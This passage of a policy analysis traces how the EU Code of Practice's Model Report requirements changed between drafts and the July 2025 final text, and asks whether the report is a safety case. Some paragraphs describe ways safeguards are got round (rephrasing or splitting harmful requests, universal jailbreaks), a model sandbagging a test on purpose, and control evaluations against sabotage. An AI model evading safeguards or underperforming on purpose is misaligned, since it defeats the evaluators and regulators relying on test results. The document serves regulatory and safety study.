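CCIA Europe also claimed that the second draft contained measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models", but did not explain how. Commenting on the third draft, eco gave a plausible explanation, which was that detailed disclosures could help malicious actors find a model's vulnerabilities. An honest Model Report might describe exactly how testers got round a safeguard, which would help criminals as well as the AI Office. This is a good reason to redact the public version, but not to leave the weaknesses out of the regulator's version. The AI Office would have to guard the reports carefully, since thieves could find the weaknesses of many leading models in one place.

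### Written findings as evidence

A company might also fear that if it wrote in its Model Report that it knew about a danger and judged it acceptable, a court or regulator could later use the report as proof of that knowledge. The Chairs had accepted a related argument, about cautious legal departments, when they removed the equivalency rule.

This argument is hard to find in companies' public statements. Microsoft came close when it asked the Chairs to make reporting "near-misses" voluntary, but it said this was because the term was unclear and the Act covered only confirmed incidents. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, by Anselm Küsters, discussed liability, but for smaller companies that adapt someone else's model. Companies may have raised the argument in private, since few would want to say publicly that they preferred not to put their risk findings in writing.

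The reply is similar to the one about documentation. Article 55 already requires providers to document their adversarial testing, so a worrying result should be on file with or without the Code. The Model Report adds the company's explanation of why it released the model anyway. A careless explanation could hurt the company in court, but a good one could help it, and a company with no explanation might have only the worrying result to show. Bryson pointed out that a court would treat an effort to comply with the Code as one piece of evidence of due diligence.

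### Critics who thought the drafts were getting weaker

Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, thought that the third draft largely codified what big American technology companies were already doing. Stelling and colleagues' finding that companies had precedents for most of the measures makes the Code look feasible, but it also partly supports this complaint. A code that mostly describes companies' current practice will not change much at those companies.

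Three of Küsters's criticisms concern the Model Report. The first is that the Chairs had "severely restricted" external audits, which he thought would favour dominant companies because they can more easily carry out audits internally. The third draft only partly supports this criticism, since it added exemptions and a delayed start but also extended external assessment before release to every identified risk. DOT Europe objected to the same rule for the opposite reason.

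He also objected to the loss of regular reassessments, because AI was developing so quickly that risks could appear unexpectedly. Industry had wanted the opposite. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft, complained that drafting and releasing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their work. It seems to share the misunderstanding about the six-month cycle that the Chairs described in March. It also warned that KPIs would create "perverse incentives", which is close to the Chairs' own reason for removing them. These similarities suggest that the Chairs may have responded to the paper, but it could have been one of many with the same complaints, and there is no evidence that they read it.

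Küsters's third point was that the Chairs had dismantled explicit protections for whistleblowers, so important information about risks might not come out in time. Losing these protections mattered more because the equivalency rule was also gone. Without protection, the two doubtful testers in the earlier example would have had even less reason to tell the AI Office what their company's Model Report left out.

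In late March 2025, a group of lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven members of the European Parliament among them. In the letter, which Fortune (2025) published in full, they wrote that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that the most important providers "must assess and mitigate", whereas the third draft made assessing several of them voluntary.

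Like eco's paper, the letter rests on the principle that a code may not change what legislators agreed. CCIA Europe had called it undemocratic to use the Code to add to the Act, and the lawmakers said the same of using it to "reinterpret and narrow down" the Act. The principle alone favours neither side, since both still have to show what the Act requires. The lawmakers could point to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes negative effects on fundamental rights. But the Act also ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and the Chairs had relied on that link to shorten the compulsory list.

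CDT, a civil society organisation, criticised that reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that Recital 110 refers to international approaches that had identified harmful bias, discrimination and harms to privacy as risks. It also objected that the draft now treated privacy as an optional risk and omitted environmental risks, although the 2025 International AI Safety Report recognised both as systemic.

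These objections concerned what the Model Report would contain, because a provider would have to argue only that the systemic risks it had identified were acceptable. A provider that did not select large-scale discrimination as a risk could write a complete and well-argued report without mentioning it. Harmful manipulation was still on the compulsory list, so providers would probably have had to consider some of the ways a model could interfere with an election. Microsoft wanted to make manipulation optional too, arguing that it depends mostly on how someone builds a model into a product and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative techniques.

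Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, met AI Office experts that week and told Fortune that there was "space for improvement". Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, welcomed the suggestions on the Code's wording. The drafters therefore knew about this objection, but there is no public evidence that they knew about most of the others.

CAIDP, a policy research centre that took part in three of the working groups, also thought the third draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act. It complained that the Chairs had dramatically cut the transparency requirements.

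### Washington and the decision to sign

In spring 2025, the US Mission to the EU sent a letter about the Code to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the letter opposed adopting the Code in its current form. One of the people who described the letter to Volpicelli and colleagues said it called the Code excessively burdensome. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* gives a stronger account, that the US insisted the Commission withdraw the Code.

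The letter was not public at the time, and none of these accounts connects it to the Model Report. It also came after the third draft, so it cannot explain the removal of the equivalency rule, the later delivery date or the end of the KPIs. At most, it could have influenced the final text. Benifei thought it possible that American pressure had already weakened the third draft. An AI Office official said in May that US companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code since the change of administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

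Companies could apply pressure more directly by refusing to sign. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. In February, Meta's Joel Kaplan had called the Code "unworkable and infeasible". These threats probably mattered more than an ordinary survey response, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies reject it. But they were too general to explain particular changes to the Model Report.

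After the final text came out on 10 July, the companies divided:

- **Meta** refused to sign. Kaplan cited legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported, but did not mention the Model Report in that statement.
- **Google** said it would sign, with the reservations about delay and trade secrets.
- **Microsoft** was likely to sign, its president Brad Smith told Reuters in an interview that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.
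- **OpenAI** planned to sign and saw the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder.
- **Mistral**, the French developer, had already signed by 17 July, according to Soder and Prović.

The trade associations remained critical. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) calls the final code's burden on providers disproportionate. Bitkom (2025), a German digital association, found the text simpler and closer to the Act than before, but considered its testing duties still very broad and vaguely worded. In the spring, twelve digital associations had called the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

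### Whether anyone objected to the name

| Objection | Raised by | Name, content or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment should be optional | Microsoft, eco, DOT Europe | Neither; it concerned how providers assess models |
| Outside assessment should be stronger | Future of Life Institute, Bryson, Küsters | Neither |
| Providers should not have to submit an early assessment | Microsoft | Neither; it concerned a separate document |
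| Disclosure endangers trade secrets or security | CCIA Europe, eco, Google | Content, where it concerned the detail in the report; otherwise neither |
| Six-monthly reports are too frequent | Unsigned industry paper | Content; it concerned keeping the report current |
| Regular reassessment should return | Küsters | Content, for the same reason |
| Rights and democracy risks should be compulsory | AI Act negotiators, CDT | Content |
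| Manipulation should be optional | Microsoft | Content |
| The Code is too burdensome or exceeds the Act | US government, Meta, CCIA Europe | Neither, as stated |

These statements contain no known public objection to the term "safety case", which is unsurprising because none of the published drafts used it. An objection could still exist in a confidential survey response or in the minutes of a private workshop. Microsoft used the drafters' own term, "Safety and Security Model Reports", without commenting on the name.

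Some commenters raised concerns about terminology. eco wanted the Code's terms for open-source models to match the Act. Bryson objected to the Code redefining the Act's terms and told the drafters to invent new ones if they needed different meanings. Neither complaint would have applied to "safety case", which the Act does not define. Bryson also wanted companies to hire people who understood safety-critical systems, the field in which engineers developed safety cases.

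## The final text, July 2025: what a Model Report must contain

The final Safety and Security chapter kept the name "Safety and Security Model Report". The terms "safety case" and "assurance case" do not appear in the chapter, its glossary or its appendices, so none of the four published texts used them.

The Chairs cut the third draft's sixteen safety commitments to ten and put the rules for the Model Report in Commitment 7. A Signatory must write the report before it places a model on the market. The report may refer to information the Signatory has already sent to the AI Office instead of repeating it, and may cover several models if the risk assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list the contents, 7.6 covers updates and 7.7 covers delivery to the AI Office.

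### Why the risk is acceptable

The provider's argument belongs under Measure 7.2, where Samwald and colleagues require three things:

- a "detailed justification" of the provider's conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with an account of its safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the provider decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

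The provider still decides in its Framework what counts as "acceptable", but Measure 4.1 limits its choices. For each risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, whereas the third draft also accepted tiers based only on harmful outcomes or scenarios. The provider can use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that every Signatory must assess. Those four are the same as in the third draft.

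In the earlier cyberattack example, testers succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in 2 with them. Suppose the Framework has a tier for models that succeed more than 10 times in 100 without safeguards, and lists the safeguards such models need. This model is in that tier because of its 40 successes, so the provider must explain why those safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The drop to 2 successes supports that explanation, but the provider must still leave a safety margin. The third draft called for numerical margins where possible, while the final text calls only for "appropriate" ones.

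In March, the tiers for each compulsory risk had to include at least one that the provider considered unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards. In July, the Chairs replaced this with a requirement to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A provider could therefore add a higher tier with stronger safeguards for each more capable model, and never name a level of capability at which it would stop. This may be realistic, because how dangerous a capability is depends partly on the safeguards around it. But it makes the justification in the Model Report more important, since the tiers alone may never rule out a release.

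A provider must now show that the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, not just each separate risk. A model just inside the limit for all four compulsory risks might fail the overall test. The Chairs did not explain how to add the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of a biological weapon, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so precisely.

The final text requires a "detailed justification", where the third draft required a "clear chain of reasoning" that provided "sufficient justification". This is mostly a change of wording, because a provider can hardly justify a conclusion in detail without connecting it to evidence. But "detailed" describes how much explanation there is, not how strong it is, so the AI Office can no longer quote the word "sufficient" to a provider whose report is long but unconvincing.

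The requirement to describe how the provider decided partly reverses another change from March, when the Chairs narrowed the required reasoning to the risk itself. A provider could probably comply by naming the committee that decided and the results the committee considered. The provider would not have to mention that it had set the launch date months earlier, or that some of its safety staff disagreed.

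### When a provider may proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or can reasonably be foreseen to become so soon, the Signatory must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This is firmer than the European Commission's third draft, which required a Signatory to compare risks with its criteria to "inform" its decision on whether to proceed, and to take "appropriate steps" if a risk was unacceptable.

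The final text drops two other duties. Providers no longer have to consider whether an acceptable risk still calls for more mitigation, so they can stop mitigating once the risk is acceptable by their own criteria. That duty somewhat resembled the UK Ministry of Defence's rule that a risk must be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Providers also no longer have to use best efforts to release models in stages, and staged access is now just one example of a safeguard.

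### The evidence

Measure 7.1 requires a provider to outline the model's design, training and capabilities, the versions it is releasing, and how it expects people to use them. The provider must also describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models. This gives the AI Office some view of internal use, but only for models that the provider later releases. The final text drops the third draft's request that companies consider notifying the Office of significant internal use.

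The provider must also specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification must include the model's principles, its priorities among instructions and the topics it should refuse, which the third draft listed only as examples. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message.

Under Measure 7.3, a provider reports its estimates of each risk and all test results relevant to understanding the risks. It explains how it ran and scored the tests, and compares the scores with human performance where applicable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. An official could learn from these samples, for example, that a model appeared to fail a cyberattack test because of a software bug. Random selection makes it harder for a provider to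 show only its most reassuring examples.

In March, the Chairs had weakened the comparison of risk with and without mitigations by requiring it only "as appropriate". They restored it in the final text, which requires providers to compare the risk with mitigations to the risk "with the model fully elicited", meaning after testers have tried as hard as they can to draw out its abilities. This works even when providers cannot remove a mitigation, because testers can push a model to its limits without undoing its original training. The provider in the cyberattack example could therefore no longer leave out the figure of 40.

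Larger companies no longer have to explain in the Model Report why each evaluation was state of the art, accurate and reproducible. Under Measure 10.1, providers instead keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, and their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method, in case the AI Office asks for them. The final text also omits the third draft's separate item on the limitations of tests, although the duty to include "any information relevant to understanding" the results probably covers serious limitations.

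In the earlier example, two testers ran out of time and expected a longer test to go worse. Their provider must describe the resources its test teams had, including time, and the appendix on testing gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It should therefore be clear from the report that the testers were short of time, but the report need not mention what they expected. However, providers must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and provide this information on request. The AI Office could then learn some of what it would have learned under the first draft's equivalency rule, if somebody wrote the doubts down and the Office knew to ask.

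Providers must describe how they identified risks beyond the compulsory four. They must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and identify which of these risks are systemic for their model. A provider can still conclude that none of them are systemic, but it can no longer ignore them without explanation.

Each provider now chooses its own security goal, whereas the third draft required at least a fixed level defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The goal must at least cover threats from insiders and from outside attackers who are not working for a state. The glossary describes these outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Model Report must state the goal and explain how the provider's safeguards meet it, which gives the AI Office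 a definite claim to check.

Under Measure 7.3, a provider must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Measure 7.5 requires information about changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. The third draft had a similar rule but focused on algorithmic improvements.

### Outside evaluators

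The Chairs kept outside evaluation compulsory for most new models, despite objections from Microsoft and DOT Europe, but narrowed the evaluators' task. The March draft required outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the July text required only the model evaluations. An evaluator could therefore confirm the figures of 40 and 2 in the cyberattack example without giving an opinion on whether the risk was acceptable.

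Under Measure 7.4, a provider must include or link to any available reports from evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain its choice of evaluator. If it used no evaluator, it must justify this. It may say that it looked early enough and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

The final text also omits the third draft's delayed start date of 2 November 2025 for this rule. This probably made little practical difference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission was to begin enforcing them only a year later.

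### Updating the report

A provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The first example in Measure 7.6 is a condition listed under Measure 7.2 coming true. A provider that listed the publication of a way around its safeguards as a condition would therefore find it hard to argue that such a publication had not affected its justification. The Chairs also removed "improvements in mitigations" from the examples, where it had made little sense.

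If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update to its Model Report, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version. If the update is required for another reason, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time".

The six-month cycle returned, but only for each provider's most capable models on the market. A provider can skip an update in any of three situations:

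- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report;
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every identified risk.

The first exception spares providers the pointless paperwork they complained about, but they still have to test a model to know that its capabilities have not changed. As part of the cycle, they must also repeat the full risk assessment, except for parts that are still appropriate, so they cannot just change the date on an old report.

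The Chairs moved the check on whether a provider has followed its Framework into a separate assessment, required at least every 12 months after release. This closes a gap in the third draft, which had tied the check to updates of the Model Report. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them, but the provider does not have to send it to the AI Office.

### Delivery to the AI Office and publication

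The provider must still give the AI Office the report by the time the model is on the market, and any updates within five business days of their approval. A new rule requires the provider to finalise its Framework at least two weeks before release, and the provider must send it to the Office within five business days of finalising it. The Office should therefore have the provider's criteria about a week before it receives the argument that the model meets them.

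However, the Office no longer receives an early assessment of each model. A provider's Framework includes estimates of when the provider will reach higher risk tiers, and the Model Report includes its development plans. But nothing replaces the early test results and mitigation plans for an unfinished model, so the Office may have less chance to raise concerns while the provider can still easily change course.

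A provider may also send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report with the information required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. For about three weeks after release, the Office might have the provider's argument but not the detailed test results, so it could read that the cyberattack safeguards worked well but be unable to check the claim. It is also unclear why a provider would need the delay, since Commitment 7 requires it to create the report before release.

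In the first draft, the report contained results but no explicit safety claim. The contents of the interim report show that by July 2025, the Chairs thought the Office should receive the reasons first if it had to wait for part of the report.

Reports to the Office must be unredacted, except where national security laws that apply to the provider require redactions. This exception is new and might matter for tests that involve classified knowledge about weapons, where an official would most want to see the evidence.

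The final text requires less public disclosure than the third draft did. Publication is still conditional, and the summary of a Model Report must still describe the results and safeguards, but the Chairs dropped the requirement to summarise the reasons for release. A provider can therefore publish a summary that contains no argument, as it could under the second draft.

### Lighter duties

A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions when compared with a "safe reference model". The provider must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model's benchmark scores must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error, and the provider must have no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. The provider can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the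 risk.

The provider still has to write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it, but it needs no outside evaluators for that risk and may avoid the six-month updates and the published summary.

The reference model must either have gone through the full process under the Code or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. In the second case, a provider could justify a new model by comparing it with one that never had a Model Report. The Chairs limited this by requiring the provider to know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

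Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, a category of somewhat larger firms, may reduce the level of detail in their reports as far as their size and capacity make necessary. Each company must be able to show that it needed the reduction. The third draft had exempted only small and medium-sized companies, and only from five specific items.

### What can be said about the causes

In March, the European Commission said it would finalise the Code based on feedback on the third draft. But unlike the second and third drafts, the final chapter has no notes explaining the changes, so there is less evidence of what caused each change.

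| Change since the third draft | Effect | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Detailed justification" replaces "clear chain of reasoning" | Mostly reworded | Unknown |
| Report describes how the provider decided | Stronger | Unknown |
| Provider may proceed only if risk is acceptable | Stronger | Consistent with ALLAI's earlier request for a firmer rule |
| No tier has to count as unacceptable | Weaker | Unknown |
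| Overall risk must be acceptable | Stronger | Unknown |
| Comparison with the fully elicited model is compulsory | Stronger | New wording is consistent with providers' objection about removing mitigations |
| Random test samples and system prompt | Stronger | Unknown |
| Explanations of test quality kept on file | Weaker | Consistent with complaints about reporting burdens |
| Provider must consider risks to rights, privacy and the environment | Stronger | Consistent with objections from lawmakers and CDT |
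| Each provider sets its own security goal | Weaker | Unknown |
| Outsiders only have to evaluate the model | Weaker | Consistent with industry objections to outside assessment |
| Wider risk landscape | Mostly reworded | Unknown |
| Early assessment of each model removed | Weaker | Chairs had announced simplification; consistent with Microsoft's objection |
| Six-month updates for the most capable models | Stronger | Consistent with Küsters's objection |
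| Delivery up to 15 business days late | Weaker | Purpose stated in the text |
| National security redactions | Weaker | Unknown |
| Public summary no longer gives reasons | Weaker | Consistent with trade-secret objections |
| Smaller firms may give less detail throughout | Weaker | A recital gives proportionality as the general reason |

The evidence is strongest for the removal of the early assessment. In a note to the third draft, the Chairs wrote that they expected to streamline these assessments further in a "fourth draft", which they never published as such. The final text also roughly follows Microsoft's proposal to move the useful parts into other documents. The Chairs had planned some simplification before they received Microsoft's paper, but the paper may have influenced how they simplified the text.

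The final measure gives a purpose for only one change in the table, the late delivery rule, which is meant to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model". That purpose does not show who asked for the rule. The return of six-month updates is harder to attribute to pressure from companies, since industry had complained about them. The Chairs may have agreed with Küsters or reconsidered on their own.

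The Chairs and vice-chairs also published a statement with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not connect either to the Model Report or any particular measure. The legal constraints might explain why publication remained conditional, because in March the Chairs had given alignment with the Act as their reason for that condition. But the constraints could also have affected many other measures, so the phrase is weak evidence about any one of them.

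The statement is more specific about whistleblower protection. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who reported systemic risks to the authorities. In the final text, non-retaliation is only one example of a healthy risk culture. The Chairs called whistleblower protection a remaining legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel, with the option of anonymity. They seem to have thought that the protection was necessary but that the Code could not provide enough of it. Such a channel would give the two doubtful testers a more direct way to reach the AI Office than anything in Commitment 7.

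The Chairs also wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Officials could not read that many detailed justifications closely, so the value of the Model Report depends partly on the Commission keeping the number of models low or hiring many more staff.

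## Whether the Model Report is a safety case under another name

By July 2025, a provider had to argue that its model's systemic risks were acceptable, which is roughly what engineers do in a safety case. The Model Report could be a safety case without having that title, because whether a document is one depends on its argument.

The table compares the four texts with the parts of a safety case. The first four rows come from the definition. The last two cover whether anyone independent had to challenge the argument and whether the company had to use the same document for its own decision. These aren't part of the definition, but they affect how far a reader can trust the argument.

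| Part | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | None | Safety and security claims of the provider's choice | The systemic risk is acceptable | Each risk and the overall risk are acceptable |
| Argument from evidence to claim | None | Clear chain of reasoning | Sufficient justification, with a safety margin | Detailed justification, with safety margins |
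| Evidence | Results with and without safeguards, with methods | The same, plus departures from rigorous testing | Longer list, but results without safeguards only "as appropriate" | All relevant results, random samples, and results for the fully elicited model |
| Context and conditions of validity | Test settings only | Conditions under which the conclusions fail | Conditions under which the reasoning fails | The same, plus assumptions about how people will use the model |
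| Independent challenge | Outside review of the report's contents at higher severity | Outside tests for some risks; outside review of the report only encouraged | Outside assessment of most new models, but not of the report | Outside tests of most new models, but not of the argument |
| Same document for the real decision | Yes | No, but the report gives the reasoning used to justify the decision | No | No, but the report describes how the provider decided |

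Over the four texts, the Model Report became more like a safety case in the respects listed in the first four rows of the table, and less like one in the last two. By the final text, the AI Office would receive a stated conclusion, but it could no longer be sure that the executives had relied on the same document.

By the ordinary definition, a provider that does everything in Measure 7.2 well has written a safety case for its model's systemic risks. The Code's use of the word "acceptable" doesn't change this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how AI developers could use safety cases, treats "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as interchangeable.

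But a provider could also write a weak justification and still claim to have complied, because Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification but not a convincing one. The Code's recitals give the AI Office a partial answer. In them, Signatories accept that every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and an official could argue that a long, unconvincing justification doesn't serve that aim.

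The other difficulty is that a safety case covers one system in one setting, while the safety chapter applies to models and not to the finished systems that companies build with them. One model might help with homework in one product and manage a company's network in another. Under the recitals, providers should consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A provider's safety argument therefore has to cover a range of settings, some of which don't exist yet, and its stated assumptions matter more than they would for Kelly's industrial press.

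### An invented model that scores 62 and 31

In an invented example, a provider gives its model 100 tasks that test one harmful capability, such as breaking into industrial control systems. The model completes 62 without safeguards and 31 with them. The provider has set 50 completed tasks as the unacceptable level.

Under the first draft, the provider would have reported both scores, its methods and the outcome of a review. It would have sent this report to the AI Office before deciding on the release, and its executives would have had to use the same report. The Framework would have contained the limit of 50, but the draft would not have required anyone to state that 31 was low enough or explain why.

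The second draft would have added that sentence and the reasoning behind it. The provider might have claimed that the model, with its safeguards, was below the unacceptable tier, and that this would no longer be true if someone published a way around them. The AI Office might have received the report only on the day of release, and the executives could have read a different paper.

Under the third draft, the provider would also have had to explain why the 19-point margin between 31 and 50 was large enough. But it could have left out the 62 if it had a good enough reason for not testing the model without safeguards.

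Under the final text, the report must include the 62, which changes the argument. Providers must base their tiers on what a model can do, so this provider has to say which score its limit applies to. If its Framework treats every model above 50 as unacceptable, whatever the safeguards, Measure 4.2 rules out the release. More likely, the provider would require particular safeguards for models above 50 and use the 31 to argue that they work. It would also need a higher tier that the model hasn't reached, perhaps at 80.

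The provider would submit this argument with at least five random samples from the test, any available reports from outside evaluators and a description of how it decided to go ahead. If the AI Office accepted that the provider was acting in good faith, the provider could send the argument first and the scores up to 15 business days later.

### From 31 to "safe enough"

A reviewer might first check how much chance could have affected the score of 31. If the 100 tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate is then probably between 22% and 40%, and a true rate of 50% would be unlikely to produce a score of 31 just because of which tasks were chosen.

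Weak testing is a bigger problem. The argument fails if real attackers do about 1.6 times as well as the testers did, since that would raise the rate from 31 to 50. If the true rate is 40, they only need to do 1.25 times as well. The provider therefore needs evidence about how hard its testers tried and how far off similar tests have been before. The model may also have detected the test and performed badly on purpose, which the Code's glossary mentions in its definition of deception.

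The 31 is also an average, which may be the wrong measure. If the safeguards stop nearly all casual users but a skilled attacker can get round them, that attacker has a model that scores 62. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template by an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, lists two ways this can happen. Attackers can rephrase a harmful request so that it looks innocent, or split it into harmless-looking pieces and give them to several models. To rule this out, the provider would need evidence of how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. For biological and chemical risks, METR suggests checking that thousands of hours of attempts don't turn up a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works against the safeguards in general.

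METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real harm. The 31 completed tasks might be the easiest ones, which any competent criminal could do without help, or they might include the one step that has stopped criminals so far. In the second case, halving the score did very little to reduce the risk.

Finally, the reviewer could ask why the limit is 50. The provider chose it and gives its reasons in the Framework, where Measure 4.1 requires the provider to justify how its tiers keep risks acceptable. A reviewer with only the Model Report could check every step up to the limit, but not whether the limit itself made sense.

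None of the four texts required an independent expert to put such challenges to a provider's written safety argument before release.

### What safety engineers would still object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, compare the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed with those in older industries. They think the AI versions use the name but leave out much of the method. They criticise work such as that of Clymer and colleagues, not the Code, but most of their criticism is a useful test of the Model Report.

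Feakins and colleagues' main objection is that AI developers write the argument too late. In aerospace, engineers build the case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made along the way, and tests in which it didn't crash are only part of the evidence. They think AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests, since a developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe.

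A provider could write a Model Report this way. Measure 7.2 requires the justification only before release, and the invented provider's result of 31 is like a plane not having crashed. A fuller argument would explain what the provider did earlier, for example whether it removed dangerous material from the training data, and why the bare model still reached 62. The final text allows this. Providers must describe how they developed the model and every safety mitigation they used, and they must run lighter tests throughout its life, but they don't have to make the development history part of the argument.

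The York authors also criticise an AI safety case that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. "The model scored 31, so the risk is acceptable" has the same fault. Measure 7.2 probably rules out anything so short, although it doesn't require providers to structure their argument in any particular way. Engineers often use diagrams to show which evidence supports which claim, and a diagram of the invented case would clearly show that nothing supported the choice of 50.

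The Code does better than the work they criticise in its use of risk management. In safety engineering, a safety case rests on risk management, in which engineers identify hazards, assess and control them, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Code requires nearly the same steps, and the Model Report records the results. The Chairs' preference for risk management standards may have led them to give up the term "safety case", but it also gave the Model Report this foundation.

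Without that foundation, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in which a company confirms what it has already decided. Some people in AI safety think the method encourages this. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. If he is right, the first draft's report had an advantage, because a team that only has to report 62 and 31 has less reason to look for a flattering interpretation than one that has to conclude the model is safe.

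Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This fairly describes good practice, but a company with a launch date may not follow it. The first draft's equivalency rule would have offered some protection. The final text requires the conclusion without that rule, so Greenblatt's objection applies more strongly to it than to either a report of results alone or a safety case that the company actually used.

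### METR's template uses both terms

METR wrote its template in April 2025, based on the third draft of the Code, and revised it on 13 August to match the final text. The template shows what a company's Framework might look like, though METR notes that it may not fully comply with the Code or represent METR's view of an ideal policy. In the section on Model Reports, METR closely follows the Code's list of contents and doesn't call the result a safety case.

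METR does use the term "safety case" elsewhere in the template, for something narrower and stricter. One of its example tiers covers models that can complete realistic machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate, or that more than double the speed of machine learning researchers. Before using such a model internally, the company would have to develop a safety case that the model "will not sabotage the AI company" and will not cause AI capabilities to accelerate unsafely. The company's governance board and a third-party organisation should both approve it.

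In a second tier, for models that could sabotage a company's safety-critical work, METR wants testers to attack the safety cases themselves using control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold when a model tries to get round them.

The Code, by contrast, lets a provider use a model internally without writing a Model Report, and it doesn't require an outsider to approve the report's argument. METR's safety case would also support a claim about particular dangers, while a Model Report has to cover all the systemic risks the provider has identified. The safety case could still be one piece of the evidence in a later Model Report.

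METR had good reason to keep the Code's name, "Model Report", for the document the Code requires, so the name doesn't show that METR thinks a Model Report is not a safety case. In the template, METR cites research on AI control, where "safety case" is already a familiar term. It also admits that methods for constructing and criticising safety cases are still limited, particularly for automated AI research and misaligned systems. A company might reasonably prefer to promise a "detailed justification" until those methods improve.

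### What the public and the AI Office can check

Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether real Model Reports contain good arguments, because a published summary can leave the argument out. The invented provider could tell the public that its safeguards halved the model's score without mentioning or defending the limit of 50. Such a summary would be poor evidence about the full report. Model cards and system cards are also poor evidence, since companies write them for other purposes.

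A company's general policy is a different document from a Model Report. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, including the Code and a Californian law on transparency in frontier AI. It applies to OpenAI's models in general and doesn't defend the release of any one of them. According to the framework, OpenAI's risk process covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. On that point the policy goes further than Commitment 7. OpenAI also cites risk management standards, including ISO 42001, as an influence, much as the Chairs did.

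The AI Office is better placed than the public to check this reasoning. On the Future of Life Institute's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, including requests for information, access to models and recalls. An official who doubted that a score of 31 meant "safe enough" could ask the invented provider for more samples from the test, or for its record of key decisions. With access to the model, the Office could try to bypass the safeguards itself and see how quickly the score rose back towards 62.

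Whether Model Reports work as safety cases depends heavily on how the Office uses these powers. Providers will have to prepare to defend their inferences if officials challenge them, but if officials mostly check that every required item is present, providers will learn to write complete reports with weak arguments. The safety chapter places duties on Signatories and doesn't require the Office to publish its questions, so outsiders may not be able to tell which approach officials are taking.

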